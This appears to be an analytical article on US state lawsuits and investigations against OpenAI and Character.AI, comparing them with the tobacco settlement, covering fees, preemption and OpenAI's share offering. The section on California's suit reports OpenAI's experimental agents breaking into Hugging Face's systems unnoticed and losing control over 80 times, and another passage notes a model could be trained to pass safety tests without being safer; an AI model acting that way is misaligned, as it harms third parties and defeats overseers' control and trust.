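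States have had some success in applying specific laws to AI companies based elsewhere. On 4 September 2026, a federal court refused to block a Minnesota law against nudification, the use of AI to make someone in a picture appear naked, while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it. The law has been in force since 1 August, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The comparison is of limited help to Florida because Minnesota's legislators had defined and prohibited one harmful use, while Uthmeier wants a judge to decide what guardrails an AI model needs and who is independent enough to approve them.

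OpenAI has already objected to courts making that kind of decision. When an attorney in Hawaii sued over the danger OpenAI's products allegedly posed to the state's residents, the company invoked the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain policy choices to elected officials. MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the suit raised "general policy grievances". Florida could face the same objection to its request to limit new models, but not to its claims about false advertising and children's data, because judges routinely decide such cases.

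### Why tobacco's remedies don't transfer easily

The marketing limits in the Master Settlement Agreement, such as those on billboards, were mostly simple to check. Florida's demand that OpenAI stop calling ChatGPT safe resembles those limits and is probably the easiest of the September terms to enforce. The demands about memory, flattery and human-like language have no real counterpart in the agreement, which restricted how the companies sold cigarettes but didn't make them redesign the cigarette. Florida is asking a judge to impose more on OpenAI than the states obtained from the tobacco companies by agreement.

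Court-ordered remedies can also be slow. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a separate case brought by the US government that the cigarette makers had deceived the public, and she ordered them to publish corrections. The companies' challenges to the order and its wording delayed the corrections, which didn't appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017. If OpenAI delayed a similar order for 11 years, today's 13-year-olds would be 24 when the warning appeared.

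The tobacco payments are even harder to copy. They reduced smoking by making it more expensive, and because each cigarette does some harm, less smoking was almost always an improvement. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, so OpenAI has no price to raise for them. If it owed a tenth of a cent for each message and a typical user sent ten a day, the charge would be $3.65 per user a year, or about $18 million for five million Floridians. OpenAI could absorb that, limit free use or seek more money from subscribers and advertisers. None of these responses would make a conversation about suicide safer, and a limit on free use would affect students asking about homework as much as teenagers in danger.

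A charge on the hours that minors spend with ChatGPT would be closer to the tobacco payments, because OpenAI would gain less from keeping them talking. But it would also reward OpenAI for classifying a 15-year-old as an adult. A better version might tie the payments to independent tests, so that OpenAI owed more when ChatGPT gave harmful answers to researchers posing as teenagers and less as it improved. The testers would have to keep changing their questions and hide them from the company, since OpenAI could otherwise train ChatGPT to pass the test without making it safer for real users.

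## Whether other lawsuits could force an industry-wide settlement

Nearly every state was suing the tobacco companies, which led them to accept terms that a judge might not have been able to impose. By early December 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general had opened a joint investigation of the company. These actions put a lot of pressure on OpenAI, but not yet on the industry as a whole. The best-known settlement over chatbots so far did not involve any states.

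### The Character.AI settlement

On 7 January 2026, it emerged that Character.AI had agreed to settle five lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The news came out through motions asking federal judges to pause the cases, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). The Florida filing described a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

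Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell Setzer was the first of the five. Two families sued in Colorado, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13. A New York mother sued over her daughter's attempted suicide. In the Texas case, one family alleged that after their 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it could understand why some children kill their parents.

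Garcia's agreement also covered Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, ABC 17 News reported. Both men had worked at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google hired them back and licensed their technology. Garcia argued that Google had helped build the product, and Judge Conway let her claims against Google go ahead. Google's presence probably mattered a great deal, because it can pay almost any award, and a start-up that loses to a family may not be able to pay. The terms are confidential, including how the defendants divided the cost.

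Character.AI admitted no liability, and its most important product change came before the deal. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. The lawsuits may well have prompted this, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company. About a week after the settlement became public, the company and the families' lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety. No court can enforce that promise unless the confidential terms include something firmer.

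Like Meta's deal with the states, this settlement doesn't show that the defendants expected to lose. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of a $50 million verdict and expects to spend $5 million on the trial. It could sensibly pay up to $10 million to settle, even though it expects to win.

The settlement also does little to help the next family that sues. It prevented the trial due in November 2026, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling that the case could proceed. Another plaintiff would have to prove their whole case without knowing how much the first five cases settled for. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that there is also no fund for other injured children, because these were individual suits and not a class action.

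Character.AI somewhat resembles Liggett, the small cigarette maker that settled before its larger rivals. But Liggett later admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over documents that helped the states sue those rivals. If Character.AI gave the families anything similar, neither side has disclosed it.

### The states so far

These are the main state actions over chatbots and AI agents:

| When | State | Target | Main subject |
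|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and August 2025 | Texas (investigations only) | Character.AI and other companies | Children's privacy; chatbots marketed as mental health support |
| June 2025 | Utah | Snap | Addictive features, including the chatbot My AI |
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Harm to children |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Chatbots that claimed to be licensed professionals |
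| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | Safety claims, design and children's data |
| October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | Much the same as Florida's suit |
| November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Unsafe testing of AI agents |

Nine states followed Florida within six months of its suit against OpenAI, whereas only Minnesota and West Virginia followed Mississippi within six months of its 1994 suit against the cigarette companies. The nine states had an easier job because they could copy the consumer protection claims that had just worked against Meta, while Mississippi had to invent a legal theory that many lawyers thought would fail.

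Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). More Democrats may still sue. *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists AI and children's online safety among the few subjects on which attorneys general of both parties agree.

The October suits are nearly identical, but Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents and that Montana included claims under its privacy law. Each state also filed in its own courts, so OpenAI could win in Kansas and still face the same claims in Iowa.

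California's suit differs from the others because it concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, not what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, filed it in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, and he doesn't name Altman.

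A year earlier, after talking to Altman about the Raine family's lawsuit, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). His office now accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To settle with every state, OpenAI would need to satisfy Bonta about laboratory security as well as Uthmeier about parents, whereas the cigarette companies faced states that all wanted roughly the same things.

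### Investigations and letters

The joint investigation matters more for an industry-wide settlement than any single suit. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of the 42-member coalition. The subpoena demands records on advertising, users' health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law it would "engage constructively" but wouldn't identify the states involved.

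*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, explains that one office usually coordinates such investigations and the members share the findings. A company can therefore negotiate with one group instead of dozens of offices, but if talks fail, dozens of states already have the documents they need to sue. Attorneys general announced their investigation of Meta's effect on teenagers in November 2021, sued in October 2023 and settled in August 2026. On the same schedule, the OpenAI coalition would sue in the spring of 2028 and settle in early 2031. It could move faster because the Meta cases have answered some of the legal questions, but a general settlement within a few months of the first suits would be unusual.

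In August 2025, 44 attorneys general also warned the big AI companies by letter that they would answer for harm to children. That December, 42 wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. The December letter is the clearest sign that the states see an industry-wide problem. But signing it took little effort, and most of the signatories haven't sued anyone over chatbots.

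Signing a 2026 letter about the Hugging Face attack was a better predictor of who would sue. Fifteen attorneys general signed it, according to the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), which led the group. Six of them sued OpenAI in October, and a seventh, Florida's, was already suing. The obvious candidates to sue next are the other eight, from Alabama, Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) shows that Alabama has also issued its own subpoena.

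### The private cases in California

Families and other users have brought most of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state suits against the company in mid-October. Nine or ten of those are state cases, which leaves roughly 70 private ones.

Many of the private suits are in California's state courts, which have grouped ChatGPT cases before one judge in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had filed a dozen complaints in the state with other lawyers before October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that many of those complaints are in the proceeding. The group filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October and expects them to be added. No trial date was known by early December.

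Coordination makes a mass settlement easier, because the plaintiffs share documents and the judge can choose a few bellwether cases to try first. But there are still few ChatGPT cases. The equivalent proceeding over social media has about 1,600 plaintiffs, and even there the defendants have settled selected cases one at a time. The ChatGPT cases are also more varied, so a verdict for the family of a teenager who died by suicide wouldn't help much in valuing a claim by a man who spent his savings on a delusion.

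On 13 October, a mother filed a proposed federal class action in northern California on behalf of her two children and other minors over OpenAI's collection of their data. If a judge lets the case proceed as a class action, a settlement could cover a very large number of children, unlike the Character.AI agreement. The settlement would still cover only data claims, since judges rarely allow class actions over deaths and psychological injuries that differ from one person to the next.

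### Who pays for Florida's lawyers

Private lawyers financed much of the tobacco litigation in the hope of a share of the recovery, and Florida has again hired a private firm. Keller Postman, which signed the OpenAI complaint with Uthmeier's office, advertises the $1.4 billion privacy settlement it helped Texas win from Meta. The firm seems likely to be working for a contingency fee, though its contract for the OpenAI case wasn't publicly known by early December. Uthmeier has said that many of the state's outside firms accept reduced rates or contingency contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG*. Cooper & Kirk is handling Florida's case against Snap on contingency, under a *Contingency Fee Agreement for Private Attorney Services* that the state has published.

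Florida tightened its rules in 2010, after the fight over the tobacco lawyers' fees. The attorney general must first find in writing that a contingency fee is cost-effective and in the public interest, as Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) sets out. The law then limits the fee to 25% of the first $10 million, with the percentage falling in steps to 5% of anything above $25 million, and to $50 million in total. Applied to recoveries of different sizes, the limits work out like this:

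| Florida recovers | Most the lawyers can receive | Share of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
| $300 million | $18.5 million | 6.2% |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $11.3 billion, as in the tobacco case | $50 million | 0.4% |

The tobacco lawyers got $3.4 billion for a recovery the size of the last example above. Under today's fee limits, a firm earns nothing extra once Florida has recovered about $930 million, so it has little financial reason to hold out for more. That could make a moderate settlement more likely. The cap, if it holds, also addresses the complaint that private lawyers would get rich at the public's expense.

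The cap on lawyers' fees may not always hold. The American Tort Reform Association's *Private Attorneys Hired by State Should Not Reap a Windfall* (2023) argues that Florida's opioid lawyers received far more than the law allows. The association lobbies against such lawsuits, but it raises a real question. If OpenAI agreed to pay Florida's lawyers separately, as the tobacco companies did, someone would have to decide whether the cap applied to that money.

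The choice of firm can be contentious too. For its case against the streaming company Roku, Florida picked a firm whose fee followed the statutory limits, even though a rival had offered to charge less. The Miami Herald calculated that the state might pay up to $750,000 more on a $25 million recovery.

Other states also have to choose between hiring outside firms and relying on their own lawyers. Edelson, a firm that has helped Minnesota and Utah sue TikTok, typically charges 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told Bloomberg Law that outside firms let a small state bring cases it couldn't otherwise afford. Hilgers is now one of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI with shared lawyers. California, which has a much larger legal staff, lists only its own lawyers on its complaint.

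Private law firms could also spread the litigation to other companies. Once a firm has written a complaint about one chatbot, it can adapt the text for another state or defendant with little extra work. Working on contingency also lets a firm sue a third or fourth AI company on behalf of a state whose legislature might never fund the suit.

### Could Congress end the lawsuits?

OpenAI would have much less reason to settle if federal law were about to displace the states' claims. Republicans in Washington have tried several times to restrict state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That autumn supporters tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys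 general objected. Congress left the provision out.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But he can't repeal state law by executive order, and he instructed officials in the order not to seek preemption of state child safety protections. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework. Congress did not appear to have passed one by early December.

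Even if a preemption bill passed, it might not help OpenAI much. These proposals mainly target laws written for AI, such as testing or reporting requirements, while Florida is suing under a general consumer protection statute. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said there will be "no liability shield" for the safety risks of AI. Preemption would end the state cases only if it covered ordinary fraud and product liability claims, and many Republican attorneys general would fight that as hard as their Democratic counterparts.

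Congress has protected an industry from this kind of litigation before. In 2005, after dozens of cities had sued gun makers, it passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which barred most such suits and ordered courts to dismiss those already under way. The gun makers never signed anything like the Master Settlement Agreement. AI companies have more money for lobbying than gun makers had, but they lack the support of a group like the millions of voters who regard gun ownership as a constitutional right.

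A federal law could instead be part of a deal, as the tobacco companies hoped in 1997. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its call for industry-wide rules after the October suits. OpenAI could plausibly accept strict national safeguards for teenagers if Congress limited the penalties for past conduct. The states would have to give up some of their claims in exchange for a law they couldn't enforce alone.

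Where a new state chatbot law already requires warnings and suicide safeguards, the attorney general has less to gain by negotiating for them in a settlement. But each law also adds rules that companies can break. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so private claims could grow while the states negotiate.

### Would rivals join?

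Cigarette makers sold nearly the same product, and four companies dominated the market, so one agreement could cover almost all of it. A single agreement would be harder to apply to chatbots because they vary more. Character.AI sells conversations with fictional characters, Snap put a chatbot inside a messaging app, and people use ChatGPT for tasks as different as tax questions and programming. A ban on romantic role-play with minors would affect Character.AI far more than an office assistant.

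The companies' legal exposure differs just as much. The states that sued in October say ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, and OpenAI is the only chatbot maker that ten states are suing. A rival facing few suits has no reason to pay into a settlement. It may even gain users if OpenAI has to restrict teenagers and some of them switch. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also download a free model and run it privately, and the states may have no company to settle with over that model.

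Meta's settlement with the states suggests a way around this, because it ties part of the payment to what YouTube and TikTok do. WDBO notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt the same measures. An agreement between OpenAI and the states could work the same way, with larger payments or stricter limits once Google, Meta and Character.AI signed up. This looks considerably more likely than a single agreement with the whole industry. The other companies' safeguards would then depend on how hard the states pressed them afterwards.

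### The share offering and the risk of bankruptcy

On 8 June, a week after Florida sued, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. The Next Web expects that OpenAI will have to disclose the multistate investigation in its prospectus. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, filed around the same time.

OpenAI's planned stock offering gives the states some leverage, because investors dislike a liability they can't estimate. If uncertainty about the lawsuits lowered OpenAI's value by just 1%, its owners would lose $8.5 billion. They would be better off if the company paid $2 billion to remove the uncertainty. OpenAI also has to be careful about what it tells investors. If its prospectus warned that ChatGPT may endanger vulnerable users, the states would quote the warning beside the company's assurances to parents.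 If the prospectus left out a risk the company knew about, shareholders could sue as well.

But OpenAI can't buy that certainty with a settlement yet. Forty states haven't sued, so settling with the ten that have would leave most of the risk in place and show the others what to ask for. OpenAI would have to negotiate with the whole coalition, which probably wants to see the documents first. Investors may also care less than the states hope. Meta's shareholders hardly reacted when the company lost $942 million in New Mexico.

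Google and Meta could fight for decades and pay any losses out of profits. OpenAI spends heavily and depends more on investors, so a settlement the size of Meta's, at up to $1.7 billion a year, would hurt it much more. Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that any lawyer looking at the number of suits would at least consider how a bankruptcy would play out. It cites Johnson & Johnson, which put its baby powder lawsuits into a subsidiary that then filed for bankruptcy. That example should discourage OpenAI, since courts rejected this approach three times. The first rejection was because the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress.

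A real bankruptcy could also produce a general settlement, since it forces everyone with a claim into one court. It would stop the families' suits against the company. States could generally continue theirs, but they would have to go through the bankruptcy court to collect penalties. Altman would get little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, couldn't be used to release the family that owned it from lawsuits unless the people suing agreed. Bankruptcy remains a remote prospect for OpenAI, which has just raised $122 billion. It would become a serious possibility if a court imposed a penalty too large for the company to pay and investors stopped lending it money.
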